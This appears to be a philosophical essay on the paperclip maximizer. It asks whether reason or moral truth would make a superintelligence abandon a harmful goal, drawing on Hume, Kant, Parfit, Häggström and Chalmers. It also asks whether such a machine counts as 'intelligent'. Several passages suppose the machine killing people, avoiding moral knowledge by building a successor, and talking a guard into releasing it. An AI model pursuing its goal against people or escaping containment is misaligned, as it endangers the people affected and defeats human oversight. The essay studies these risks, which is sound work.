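Helen and Omar disagree about whether the suffering that the paperclip maximizer causes gives it a reason to stop, which would make carrying on a mistake. Experiments on small models wouldn't settle this, because Helen and Omar would predict the same results. If Helen is right that the suffering does give it a reason, there is a further question about behaviour, which is whether the machine would stop if it came to see its mistake.

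### Whether reason can choose an end

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning alone never moves anybody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared about nothing the total could affect, knowing it would not change what he did. By reasoning we discover what exists and what causes what, but only desires, which Hume called passions, make us act. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

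Hume argued that reason can't show a desire to be mistaken. He thought that only something that represents the world, such as a belief, can get the world wrong, and that a desire represents nothing, so it can't conflict with the facts any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall can. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when someone chooses means that won't get them what they want, but he held that the fault in both cases is in the belief. Otherwise, in his view, it isn't contrary to reason even to choose "the destruction of the whole world" over a scratched finger.

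The paperclip maximizer passes both tests, since it has no false beliefs about paperclips and chooses means that work. Someone who longs for a fruit may stop wanting it after learning that it tastes bad, but the machine doesn't want paperclips for some further quality that they might turn out to lack.

Omar can accept all this and still be appalled by the machine. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, wrote that actions can be "laudable or blameable" but not reasonable or unreasonable. Omar can also explain why Helen thinks reason supports her view. Hume held that some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. Helen's concern for the machine's victims may feel to her like something she has worked out.

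The weak point is the claim that a desire represents nothing. People are usually angry at somebody for something, and wanting a thing often involves seeing it as good in some way. If so, a desire could be mistaken much as a belief can. Scholars also disagree about what Hume meant by his claims about reason and morality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes. But Omar could give up the general theory of desire and keep his view of the machine, because it might pursue paperclips without seeing them as good.

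### Ends that reason commands

Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, argued that reason can command ends as well as find means to them. Every action, he said, has an end, so if reason could never command an end, all its commands would take the form "if you want this, do that". There would then be no categorical imperative, a command that applies to you whatever you want, and Kant thought this would destroy moral philosophy. He therefore held that some ends are duties, namely one's own perfection and the happiness of others.

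This argument starts from the belief that we have unconditional duties. Omar can instead start from the view that reason doesn't require us to pursue any end, and conclude that we have no unconditional duties. He could still do moral philosophy by basing morality on feelings of approval and blame, as Hume did.

If Kant is right, though, being a machine doesn't exempt the optimizer. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he says that the rule against lying applies to all rational beings, not just human ones. In a passage from the same book that SparkNotes reprints, he says that the ends people adopt at pleasure have worth only in relation to their desires, whereas a rational being exists as an end in itself. By this account, the machine's victims are ends in themselves, while paperclips have worth only in relation to its desire for them.

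Yet Kant gives Helen no reason to expect the machine to behave well. He says in the same book that intelligence can become "extremely bad and mischievous" when it serves a bad will, and that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous. *On Moral Principles*, another excerpt from Kant, distinguishes a will that reason infallibly determines from one that is also subject to other impulses. Human beings have the second kind, so they can recognize the moral law and break it. Helen could accept all of this and still expect the factories to keep running.

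A Kantian might even agree with Omar about the mistake. Kant thought that others can force me to serve their purposes but not to adopt them, because "I can have no end except of my own making". If engineers gave the machine its goal, perhaps it has no ends in this sense and isn't a rational agent. It would then be as incapable of a mistake of reason as a landslide is, though that wouldn't make it any easier to stop.

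### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If we agree with Parfit that the man is irrational, he is a counterexample to Hume's view. Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the pain will be just as bad. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. But given a choice between a painful operation next Tuesday and a much less painful one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. Parfit writes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

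The man passes both of Hume's tests. Hume would presumably have accepted this, since he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason for someone to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has some reason to think a desire can be irrational without any false belief or bad plan. If it can, Omar can't defend the machine just by pointing out that it knows the facts and plans well.

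The man's case is very different from that of a paperclip maximizer. He cares about his pain on other days, and he makes an exception that he knows corresponds to no difference in how the pain feels, so we can criticize him by appealing to something he already cares about. A machine whose only goal has always been paperclips makes no such exception. A closer parallel would be a machine that valued every paperclip except those it made on a Tuesday.

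The pain is also the man's own. Someone might think he has a reason to avoid agony because he will be the one to feel it, but deny that the machine has a reason to spare anybody else. Helen would need a second argument, that the line between oneself and others is as arbitrary as the line between Tuesday and Wednesday. Parfit thought the two lines had a lot in common, but this is much more controversial than his judgement about the man. And if the machine feels nothing, the argument can't start from the machine's own pain.

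Even if the machine is exactly like Parfit's man, we shouldn't expect it to change its goal. He already knows everything that could show him his mistake, and he still books the operation for Tuesday. If he is irrational, an agent can have all the facts and plan well and still be irrational, which is compatible with everything Omar predicts about the machine.

### The argument from moral realism

Some moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, think a superintelligence would correct mistakes of this kind. Their argument has three steps:

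1. Some things are worth pursuing and others aren't. Happiness is, and paperclips aren't.
2. A mind that reasoned vastly better than ours would discover this, along with many other truths.
3. If it reasoned well, it would then pursue what is worth pursuing.

The usual reply is that we can easily imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. Realists answer that we can also imagine a mind that reasons brilliantly about everything else but denies evolution. A few clever people are like this, but nobody would expect it of a mind millions of times more capable than ours, because the abilities it used elsewhere would also lead it to the truth about evolution. Nobody would expect a machine that had conquered the earth to be ignorant of calculus, either. Realists add that we can't see or touch mathematical truths any more than moral ones, so a mind that can discover mathematical truths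 might also discover moral ones.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being able to imagine such a machine shows that it is likely. But a machine that denied evolution would fail to predict that bacteria become resistant to drugs, and one that didn't know calculus would build bad factories, so both would make fewer paperclips. A machine that was wrong about what is worth wanting would make just as many, provided it could predict what people believe about morality. A paperclip maximizer would therefore have a reason to correct the first two errors but no obvious reason to correct the third.

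A goal-indifferent optimizer might not find the moral truth even if it looked. If a false moral outlook can be as consistent as the true one, a thinker who removes contradictions will move toward whichever consistent outlook is nearest to their starting views, and a machine that starts out valuing only paperclips has few contradictions to remove. Realists reply that reasoning does more than make our opinions consistent, and that it let people grasp how bad slavery was. That may be so, but those people already cared about somebody. Highly intelligent philosophers have also reasoned about ethics all their lives without agreeing.

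The comparison has a more serious limitation, which is that someone who denies evolution has a false belief and the machine may not. It could agree with Helen that paperclips are worthless and go on making them, so the argument depends heavily on its third step. Critics point to clever psychopaths, who can explain why cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway. Realists answer that people often fail to do what they have most reason to do, but that a fully rational agent would do it. This answer makes acting on moral truths part of what "fully rational" means. We would then have to ask whether a powerful machine would be fully rational, and we couldn't tell that from its skill at planning.

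Wording also affects how plausible the realist view sounds. Stuart Armstrong observes in *General purpose intelligence* that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would carry out the same task. He borrows an online commentator's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Anyone who finds only the claim about rational beings plausible has reason to ask what the word "rational" adds, though the contrast doesn't refute the realists, since "algorithm" may make a mind sound simpler than it is.

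### Three conditions

The combined view that led Häggström to criticize his own reply to Lindenfors would force a superintelligence to behave morally. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and it has three parts:

- **Moral realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
- **Moral cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. (Philosophers more often use this term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false.)
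- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

If any of the three is false, morality needn't change the machine's course.

| What is the case | What the paperclip maximizer can do |
|---|---|
| There is no objective morality | Carry on, with nothing to discover |
| There is one, but the machine can't learn it | Carry on in ignorance |
| The machine learns it, but needn't act on it | Carry on, knowing that it is doing wrong |
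| All three conditions hold | Give up paperclips once it learns what morality requires |

In the third case, Häggström says the machine might respond "Yes, but so what" to a proof that it was doing wrong. In the fourth, it could keep its goal only if morality happened to favour paperclips, which he considers unlikely.

The second condition should be stronger, because an agent that can learn something may never do so, and may even have a reason not to. If the machine suspected that moral knowledge would force it to give up paperclips, it would expect to make more of them by avoiding ethics, or by first building a successor that could not learn it. So the machine will change course only if it learns the moral truth before it can take such precautions.

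All three conditions must hold, so their combined probability is lower than that of any one of them, unless some are certain. If you think there is a 50% chance that an objective morality exists, a 60% chance that the machine would learn it if it did, and a 30% chance that it would then have to act on it, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. If you otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and you are sure that true morality protects us, your estimate should fall to 9.1%. These numbers are illustrative, but Häggström also concludes that the possibility of all three lowers the risk without removing it.

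Hume had made similar demands of philosophers who thought that right and wrong bind every rational mind. They had to show what right and wrong consist in, and then that knowing this must influence every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differed otherwise. The second step was needed because "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Hume thought they could do neither. We learn what causes what only from experience, so we can't work out in advance how moral knowledge would affect a mind. Nobody has any experience of a superintelligence, which makes the third condition especially hard to establish.

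### Whether moral belief motivates

Hume argued that because morality moves us to act and reason alone can't, we don't discover morality by reason alone. This suggests a dilemma for anyone who relies on the third condition. If a moral judgement includes a feeling, a machine without the feeling hasn't fully made the judgement, however much it knows, but if the judgement is only a belief, the machine can make it and remain unmoved. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume thought that morality would have no tendency to regulate the lives of people who had lost all warm feelings for virtue and all disgust at vice.

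Helen could reject the dilemma and say that some beliefs motivate us on their own, but the third condition requires moral belief to outweigh desire every time. Kant thought that no human being is so depraved as to break the moral law without some inner resistance. If the same is true of the machine, its belief that killing is wrong might lead it to choose the less cruel of two equally productive plans, but its desire for paperclips could still outweigh its reluctance to kill.

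The third condition also requires moral belief to guide an AI's behavior even when its designers try to prevent this. Armstrong points out that designers with immoral goals would program their AI not to care about morality. Someone who accepts the condition must think that these designers would always fail, or that their AI would be too limited to learn moral truths.

Helen could make the third condition safe by saying that the machine believes killing is wrong only if it stops killing. But this would make the second condition harder to meet. Even if the machine wrote superb essays on ethics, we couldn't tell whether it had any moral beliefs in her sense until we saw whether it stopped killing.

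### What morality might require of the machine

If all three conditions hold, the machine would do what is right, but that might not include keeping us alive. If morality required maximizing pleasure, for example, the machine would replace us.

Häggström considers what would happen if this morality were true but didn't compel machines to follow it. People might then be able to choose a superintelligence's values, and would have to decide between what was best for humanity and what was best for the universe. Bostrom suggested a compromise, in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way but convert almost all the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, into whatever produces the most pleasure. A machine that had to follow this morality might not agree to the compromise, because a galaxy full of human beings would contain less pleasure than the machine could produce there.

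Some realists accept this consequence and say that if it would be objectively good for a machine to kill us, we shouldn't try to prevent it. Their position is consistent, but it means that a wise machine might not be safe.

### When no simpler words are left

Omar and Helen have restated their dispute without the word "intelligent". We can try to remove "reason" too. Helen might then say that the machine ought to stop. If we also bar "ought", she might say that the suffering counts in favour of stopping, or that stopping would be right. All these expressions are closely related in meaning to the barred words.

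Subscripts don't help much either. Let a reason<sub>1</sub> be a fact that shows how an action would serve the agent's goals, and a reason<sub>2</sub> a fact that counts in favour of an action whatever the agent wants. Helen and Omar agree that the suffering gives the machine no reason<sub>1</sub> to stop, but Helen says it gives the machine a reason<sub>2</sub> and Omar denies this. They have stated their disagreement clearly, but only by using "counts in favour of", which means much the same as "reason", the word they were trying to avoid.

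Being unable to restate a dispute without the disputed word usually suggests that the dispute is verbal. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and uses, and disagree only about whether it is a car, they have nothing left to find out about the vehicle. But Chalmers allows an exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall", its speakers couldn't restate a disagreement about somebody's height without that word, even though the disagreement might be real.

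Chalmers calls a dispute a bedrock dispute if it is real but nobody can restate it in more basic terms, and he calls the concept it is about a bedrock concept. In his main example, a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, agree about everything an action involves and everything it leads to, but disagree about whether it is right. They can replace "right" with "ought", but they probably can't state their disagreement without any moral words. Chalmers thinks the disagreement may still be real. He suggests the same is true of some disputes about whether mice are conscious.

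If people could call a dispute bedrock whenever they got stuck, no dispute would ever be verbal. Ruth, for example, could say that she and Omar disagree about a basic concept of intelligence that nobody can explain. Chalmers says people can rarely justify calling a dispute bedrock, and offers some fallible signs of when they can. A concept is more likely to be bedrock if it keeps turning up when we analyse other concepts and resists analysis itself. "Ought" fits this description well. A worthwhile goal is roughly one that somebody ought to pursue, or at least has good reason to, and a justified belief is roughly one that somebody ought to hold or may hold. "Intelligent" fits it poorly, because what Omar and Ruth each mean by the word is easy to explain.

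Another sign is that a question stays open after someone proposes a definition. Suppose Omar says that having a reason to do something just means that doing it would serve your goals. Parfit's man knows that having the operation on Tuesday serves his goals, but it still makes sense to ask whether he has any reason to choose it. This isn't conclusive, because people once wondered whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O, and it was. But it suggests that Omar's definition leaves something out.

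Philosophers disagree about whether "ought", "reason", "right" or "good" is the most basic concept in this family. Omar and Helen don't have to decide because, as Chalmers notes, a family of concepts might be bedrock even if no member is more basic than the rest.

Helen accepts that stopping wouldn't serve the machine's goal, so she and Omar have a real dispute only if he means more than that. He might deny that anything counts in favour of an action except by serving somebody's goals. Or he might say that he can't understand "counts in favour of" unless somebody tells him whose goals are at stake, in which case they would disagree about whether Helen has a distinct concept at all. Moral subjectivists similarly hold that people who agree about all the other facts but disagree about morality are only referring to different preferences.

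Omar would find this last position hard to maintain. When he argues with Clara about what people could build, he thinks that good evidence gives her a reason to change her mind whether or not she wants to. He seems to understand this kind of reason, so he can hardly call reasons for action of the same kind unintelligible. He could reply that evidence matters only to someone who wants true beliefs, but then he would have to say that a person who didn't care about the truth had no reason to believe it. "Reason" and "ought" are therefore good candidates for bedrock concepts, and Helen's dispute with Omar is probably real if he denies that such reasons exist. Helen could still be wrong about the machine, since two people can share a concept that nothing fits.

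### A difference in attitude

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe special moral facts. On this view, when Helen says that the machine has a reason to stop, she is holding it to a standard that she applies to every agent, whatever its goals, rather than reporting a fact that Omar has missed. Omar would switch the machine off just as quickly, but he sees it as a hazard, like a flood, rather than as something that reasons badly, while Helen might feel that someone should at least try to argue with it.

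On this reading, the two sides could agree about every fact and still disagree, as a couple can agree about the climate and cost of living in two cities but disagree about where to move. Such disputes aren't verbal, because the two sides would still disagree after defining their terms more carefully. Chalmers adds that an expressivist can treat moral concepts as bedrock while denying that they refer to any property in the world.

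Expressivists can condemn the machine as firmly as anyone. Häggström cites Simon Blackburn, an expressivist who complains that some realists do little more than thump the table and say "it is true that you mustn't stomp babies". Blackburn is just as certain that you mustn't. But if moral judgements are attitudes, a machine can't acquire them simply by discovering more facts. It would also have to come to care. So under expressivism Helen and Omar really do disagree, but the view gives her no reason to expect greater intelligence to make the machine care.

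### When "irrational" changes a prediction

People can mean several things by calling the machine irrational, and only some of those meanings give us a reason to expect it to behave differently.

| What the speaker means | What to expect |
|---|---|
| It has false beliefs or chooses bad means | Some of its plans will fail, and it will change them if it finds the error |
| Its goals conflict with one another | It may waste effort, and its goals may change as it resolves the conflict |
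| It ignores reasons that apply whatever it wants | Nothing different, on this ground alone |
| It ignores such reasons, but will come to see them and will then have to act on them | It will give up paperclips if those reasons require it |
| The speaker condemns its goal | Nothing different from the machine, though the speaker may try to stop it |

Clara uses the word in the first way when she says the machine would plan badly. Omar can test her claim by watching what the machine does. Helen uses the word in the third way. She could keep doing so even if the machine covered the earth with factories, because nothing it did would show that it had no reason to stop.

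If Helen adds that the machine would stop once it saw its mistake, she is making a forecast, which belongs in the fourth row. Suppose engineers examined the machine's thinking and found that it had concluded that paperclips were worthless and used this conclusion correctly in its other reasoning, but kept making paperclips anyway. That would be good evidence against her forecast, though she could still maintain that the machine was making a mistake. She should say beforehand what would count as seeing the mistake, because otherwise she could always reply that the machine hadn't truly seen it.

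## Why people argue over the word when they agree on the facts

Omar and Ruth agree about everything the paperclip maximizer can do, but Omar calls it intelligent and Ruth refuses to. Perhaps one of them has misunderstood the word.

### What people mean by "truly"

Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either of them. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) argues that when people call somebody intelligent in everyday life, they mean the person is comparatively good at solving intellectual problems "that an interpreter deems worth solving". Omar thinks designing factories and outwitting generals are problems worth solving, since somebody might need to do either for a good purpose. Ruth may think the problem most worth solving is what to aim for, which the machine has never attempted. On Curry's account, both could be using the word correctly.

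People also sometimes apply a word to somebody in one sense and withhold it in another. Phillips and Plunkett's *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (2023) describes experiments on this that Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman ran in 2013. Participants read about a man called George, who runs experiments and analyses data for a company but doesn't care about finding the right answers. They then used a seven-point scale to rate the statement that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and the statement that ultimately, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one.

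For "scientist" and similar words, participants on average rated both statements slightly above the midpoint. For words like "pharmacist", they agreed with the first statement and rejected the second. In the pharmacist example, Laura fills prescriptions and warns customers about dangerous combinations of drugs, but cares only about her pay and benefits. Participants did the reverse for words like "zebra", after reading about a striped animal that turned out to have a donkey's DNA.

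Knobe, Prasada and Newman concluded that "scientist" expresses a dual character concept, which has two sets of criteria. One consists of concrete features, such as conducting experiments and writing papers. The other is the abstract value those features usually serve, here the pursuit of empirical knowledge.

"Intelligent" might work the same way. Its concrete features would be skills such as prediction and planning, and the value they usually serve might be finding out what is worth doing and doing it. People could then say that the paperclip maximizer is intelligent in a sense but not truly intelligent. This would explain why the objection appeals even to people who agree that the machine plans well.

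Apparently nobody has tested "truly intelligent" in this way, and there is some reason to doubt that it would work like "true scientist". *Jack is a True Scientist* proposes that the value attached to a word like "scientist" is a commitment to fulfil an idealized function. People take on such a commitment when they become scientists, but not by being clever.

In an unpublished manuscript, *In a Deeper Sense*, Knobe now gives a broader account that could more easily cover "truly intelligent". He points out that people use "true" in much the same way when they say that a usurper isn't the true king, or that a cheerful woman with deep private doubts about her life doesn't have true happiness. He also thinks there is no fixed list of words that work like this. If a railroad magnate kidnapped the United States transportation secretary and took over the job, people might start saying that the magnate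 wasn't the true transportation secretary, although nobody had needed to distinguish two senses of that title before. Similarly, people might start distinguishing true intelligence from superficial intelligence once they met a brilliant machine with a terrible goal.

Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual character concepts exist. They produced the same pattern with words that were supposed to lack a dual character, such as "table of contents". In one example, a translator's table of contents lists essays that don't exist and gives the wrong page numbers. Across such cases, on a scale from 0 to 100, participants' agreement averaged 55 that the word applied in a sense and 62 that it didn't truly apply. Phillips and Plunkett also made the pattern disappear with words that were supposed to have a dual character. For example, they described a soldier who takes criticism badly and picks petty fights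 with his comrades. In such cases, participants clearly accepted that the word applied and rejected the statement that it didn't.

In their third study, Phillips and Plunkett kept the original descriptions and changed only who was asking. One described Greg, who paints whatever is fashionable to get rich. Some participants read that artists gossiping in a café wondered whether Greg counted as an artist. Others read that tax lawyers wondered the same thing because they had to decide which of them should handle his case. Across ten words, average agreement that the word applied was 54 in settings like the café and 59 in settings like the law firm. Average agreement that it didn't apply was 49 in the first and about 42 in the second. The differences are modest, but they suggest that people apply these words partly according to what the speakers need them for.

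The original results were evenly split overall, but they also differed greatly between words. Participants mostly denied that the unsatisfactory comedian was a comedian, and mostly accepted that the unsatisfactory criminal was a criminal. Knobe notes, however, that in Phillips and Plunkett's own data, many participants who said a word didn't truly apply also agreed that it applied in a sense. So at least some people seem to have both senses in mind at once.

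Researchers could repeat the third study with the paperclip maximizer. Some participants would read about engineers deciding how securely to lock up the machine, and others about a town deciding whom to honour with a statue. If Phillips and Plunkett are right, the first group should be more willing to call the machine intelligent.

The researchers would need to choose their questions carefully. In *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021) found that gender terms looked like dual character concepts only on measures that relied on cues about how to interpret the words. A question with "truly" or "ultimately" in it may encourage people to draw a distinction they otherwise wouldn't.

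The survey might show that Omar or Ruth had misused an English word, but we would learn nothing about any machine from it. If 80% of people said that the paperclip maximizer isn't truly intelligent, an engineer would be no closer to knowing whether it could talk a guard into opening a door. But the survey might help predict whether the guard would trust a machine that his employers called intelligent. That could matter a great deal, so Omar and Ruth have a reason to care about the word.

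### Arguing about a word by using it

People often argue about how to use a word without saying so. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) calls such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use the word in conflicting ways, and by doing so each recommends their own usage.

Plunkett and Sundell's best-known example is a debate that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century should include the racehorse Secretariat. They suppose that everyone knew how fast the horse was and which races he had won. One side applied "athlete" to animals and the other didn't, so each may have said something true in its own sense of the word. But anyone who calls Secretariat an athlete in such a debate is also suggesting that people use the word to include him, and the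 other side rejects that suggestion. The two sides still disagree, because nobody can follow both suggestions.

Plunkett and Sundell apply the same analysis to a policy debate about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which counts as torture any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering in order to punish someone or obtain information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. Each speaker's claim is true by the definition that speaker uses. But by saying that waterboarding isn't torture, the second speaker also conveys that we should use a definition that excludes it when deciding how to treat prisoners, and that claim is well worth arguing about.

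The topic of such a dispute can differ from the reason people have it. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose which car to buy. Likewise, the people on the radio were arguing about the word "athlete", perhaps because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

Suppose Omar and Ruth have to write a public warning about the paperclip maximizer. Omar wants to call it "extremely intelligent" because he fears that people will expect to outwit it if they are told it is unintelligent. Ruth fears that Omar's wording will lead people to ask it for advice. They want the warning to have the same effect, and they could find out which wording works better by showing both versions to a few hundred people.

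Their disagreement might go deeper, because Ruth also thinks people should save their praise for things that deserve it, even if nobody is misled. Showing people two versions of the warning wouldn't settle that.

The philosopher Charles Stevenson described disputes of this kind in his 1938 paper "Persuasive Definitions". According to Plunkett and Sundell, he thought that in many seemingly ordinary disputes, speakers are pressing each other to change which descriptive criteria go with a word's favourable or unfavourable emotional force. Someone who says that *real* intelligence is knowing what is worth wanting may be trying to shift people's admiration for intelligence from clever planning to good judgement. Plunkett and Sundell think Stevenson noticed something important. But they don't assume, as he did, that emotional force is part of what such words mean, and they think speakers try to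 change many other aspects of meaning too.

Knobe thinks that saying something is "not truly" a certain thing differs from negotiating over a word. If you say that you grew up middle-class and I reply that you grew up rich, I want you to drop the standard by which you counted as middle-class. But someone who says that Ayn Rand's work isn't truly philosophy doesn't want libraries to stop classifying it as philosophy. The insult depends on her work being philosophy in the ordinary sense. It wouldn't be an insult to say that a restaurant review isn't truly philosophy, or that a stapler isn't truly intelligent.

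Omar could therefore ask Ruth whether the paperclip maximizer is intelligent in any sense. If she says yes, she may only be disparaging the machine, and Omar can do the same without changing how he uses the word. If she says no, she probably wants him to stop calling it intelligent, and they can negotiate over how to use the word.

### The history of a compliment

People care who gets called intelligent partly because the word has long been a compliment, and withholding it can be an insult. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review the resulting quarrels over tests of human intelligence. Critics have called the tests racist, partly because teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups of test-takers more than others. Disability advocates have objected that standardized tests don't measure what disabled people can do in a wider social setting. Another worry is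 that the tests leave out most of what people associate with intelligence but are still called intelligence tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring summed this up in 1923 when he wrote that intelligence "is what the tests test". Few people would have minded so much if the tests had been called tests of skill at puzzles.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Stephen Cave (2020), among others, for the view that defining or measuring a concept that both describes and evaluates inevitably builds ethical values into it. This applies to machine intelligence too. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which gives less weight to work that nobody pays for. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. A machine that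 could prove theorems but had no body would fail this test.

Omar's instrumental sense isn't entirely neutral either. He can apply it without judging whether a final goal is worth pursuing, but he still has to decide which abilities matter. If one machine is better at mathematics and another at calming a frightened child, he has to give one skill more weight to say which machine is more intelligent.

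Companies use the word because it is attractive. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) observes that they increasingly market their systems as "smart" and "intelligent". It also describes a rise in "seeming intelligence", the impression users get that a system is intelligent. People with that impression may trust the system more than it deserves, especially if they take "intelligent" to imply good judgement as well as skill.

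### Which usage to choose

The narrow, instrumental usage lets people describe how capable a dangerous machine is without seeming to praise what it does. Someone guarding the paperclip maximizer needs to know that it will find any weakness in its containment, and "intelligent" in Omar's sense conveys this. His usage also leaves open whether capable machines tend to have good goals, which is a question for evidence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a similar possible argument for keeping human-like thought processes out of the definition of AGI. Whether a machine needs such processes to match human performance is an empirical question, and "settling open-ended empirical questions through definitions is bad epistemic practice". The same argument applies to building good goals into the definition of intelligence.

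Even when "intelligent" is used in the narrow sense, people may still hear it as praise. Omar may explain on his first page that "superintelligent" implies nothing about wisdom, but many readers will soon be imagining something wise. Engineers who use the word this way every day might also come to think that a more intelligent system is a better one, and forget to ask what it will be used for.

Ruth's wider usage makes that question hard to forget. If a company announced that its new system was the most intelligent ever built, people who use the word her way would ask what it was trying to do and whether that was worth doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to be explicit about the values in their definitions, and they want the public, not just large companies, to help decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth imagining. They don't propose Ruth's definition, and Omar could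 follow their advice by stating which abilities he counts and why. But they share her concern that a definition that looks purely technical can hide a choice about ends.

The wider usage is more dangerous because "unintelligent" sounds harmless. People who hear that the maximizer isn't truly intelligent may conclude that it can't outwit them, and fail to guard against it. Ruth knows that this doesn't follow, but the people she talks to may not. Her usage could also help people make their own aims sound wise. For example, a government could call a machine intelligent because it served the government's purposes, and dismiss any machine that didn't as stupid.

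The narrow usage seems better for predicting what a machine will do, and "capable" or "good at planning" may be better still because they carry less praise. Ruth can call the machine capable but unwise, which is both alarming and accurate. But a teacher who wants to persuade clever pupils that cleverness isn't enough might do well to tell them that real intelligence includes choosing good ends.

Omar and Ruth don't have to choose one usage for every setting. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) point out that speakers may apply different standards to the same word in different settings, and that their recommendations can differ in scope. Omar could win the argument about the engineers' safety report and Ruth the one about the school's motto. Plunkett and Sundell add that people who negotiate over a word just to pass the time may think neither proposal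 is better.

### Objections to the negotiation account

Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that people can negotiate over a word of praise without disagreeing about anything's value. She imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise an exceptional painter's work. After the painter seduces him, he writes that her painting is beautiful. His reasons for using the word have nothing to do with the painting's aesthetic qualities. Marques mainly objects to Sundell's later proposal that metalinguistic negotiation could explain evaluative disputes about taste and beauty in general.

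Similar cases can arise with "intelligent". Two sales representatives might argue over whether to call a machine intelligent because one sells it and the other sells its rival. They would be negotiating over the word, but neither would have to care whether the machine's goal is worthwhile. Marques also argues that people can have evaluative disputes without negotiating over a word. That seems right too, since two people who used "intelligent" in the same way could still disagree about whether paperclips were worth making.

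Plunkett and Sundell can accept much of this. They had already distinguished what speakers are arguing about from their reasons for arguing, and in 2023 they listed differences in motive as one of the main ways in which negotiations vary. They also say that they have mostly tried to show that their analysis is plausible for a range of disputes, and have rarely tried to prove that it fits a particular one. The art critic's case doesn't refute that modest claim, but it shows that even after we identify a negotiation, we have to find out why the speakers care about the word before we can tell whether they disagree about anything important.

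In *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2022), Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh ask whether people in these negotiations really disagree. According to Plunkett and Sundell, the two people who argue about waterboarding disagree about which definition of "torture" best fills a certain role in their decisions. But if applying the word differently shows that they mean different things by it, they may also have different roles in mind. One may be thinking mainly about human dignity and the other about public safety, in which case they would again be talking past each other, this time about what the word is for.

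This objection seems particularly strong against Omar and Ruth. Omar may think the word "intelligent" is for describing what a machine can do, while Ruth may think it is for identifying what people should admire. Both can accept that his definition suits the first purpose better and hers the second, and then it is hard to say what they disagree about.

Omar and Ruth do disagree if they have a decision to make together. The public warning has one purpose, and they have to decide whether to call the machine intelligent in it. Similarly, in another of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, two cooks who argue about whether a chili is spicy have to decide whether to add more spice. If Omar and Ruth are only chatting in a pub, they may have no such decision to make. They could still disagree about which of the two jobs matters more, but they would have to say so, because arguing about the machine won't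 reveal that disagreement.

Schroeter and colleagues prefer the traditional view that people in serious moral and legal disputes share a meaning and disagree about what it applies to, because, they argue, it better explains what people commit themselves to in such disputes. Some people do seem to be trying to discover what intelligence is, more than negotiating how to use the word. Goertzel, for example, wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why some goals are stupid.

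Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers often have mistaken ideas about how their own language works, so their account can be right even if the people in a dispute would reject it. That is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test. Whether the account is right matters less for the paperclip maximizer than for morality or law, because finding out that Omar and Ruth share a meaning wouldn't change what either of them expects the machine to do.

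### The same argument about AGI

People argue similarly about whether today's systems are already AGI, which many of them understand as AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement and checks whether each would support the claim.

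| What the definition counts | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacing human workers | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Reaching a certain level on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Matching the profile of a well-educated adult on psychological tests | No |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No |
| Nothing in particular, because the term is not useful | Declines to say yes or no |

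Some of these answers may be out of date, because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and systems have improved since. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says others need to repeat the exercise. But the answers differed on the same evidence because the definitions measure different things. Something similar happened in 2023, when researchers said they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

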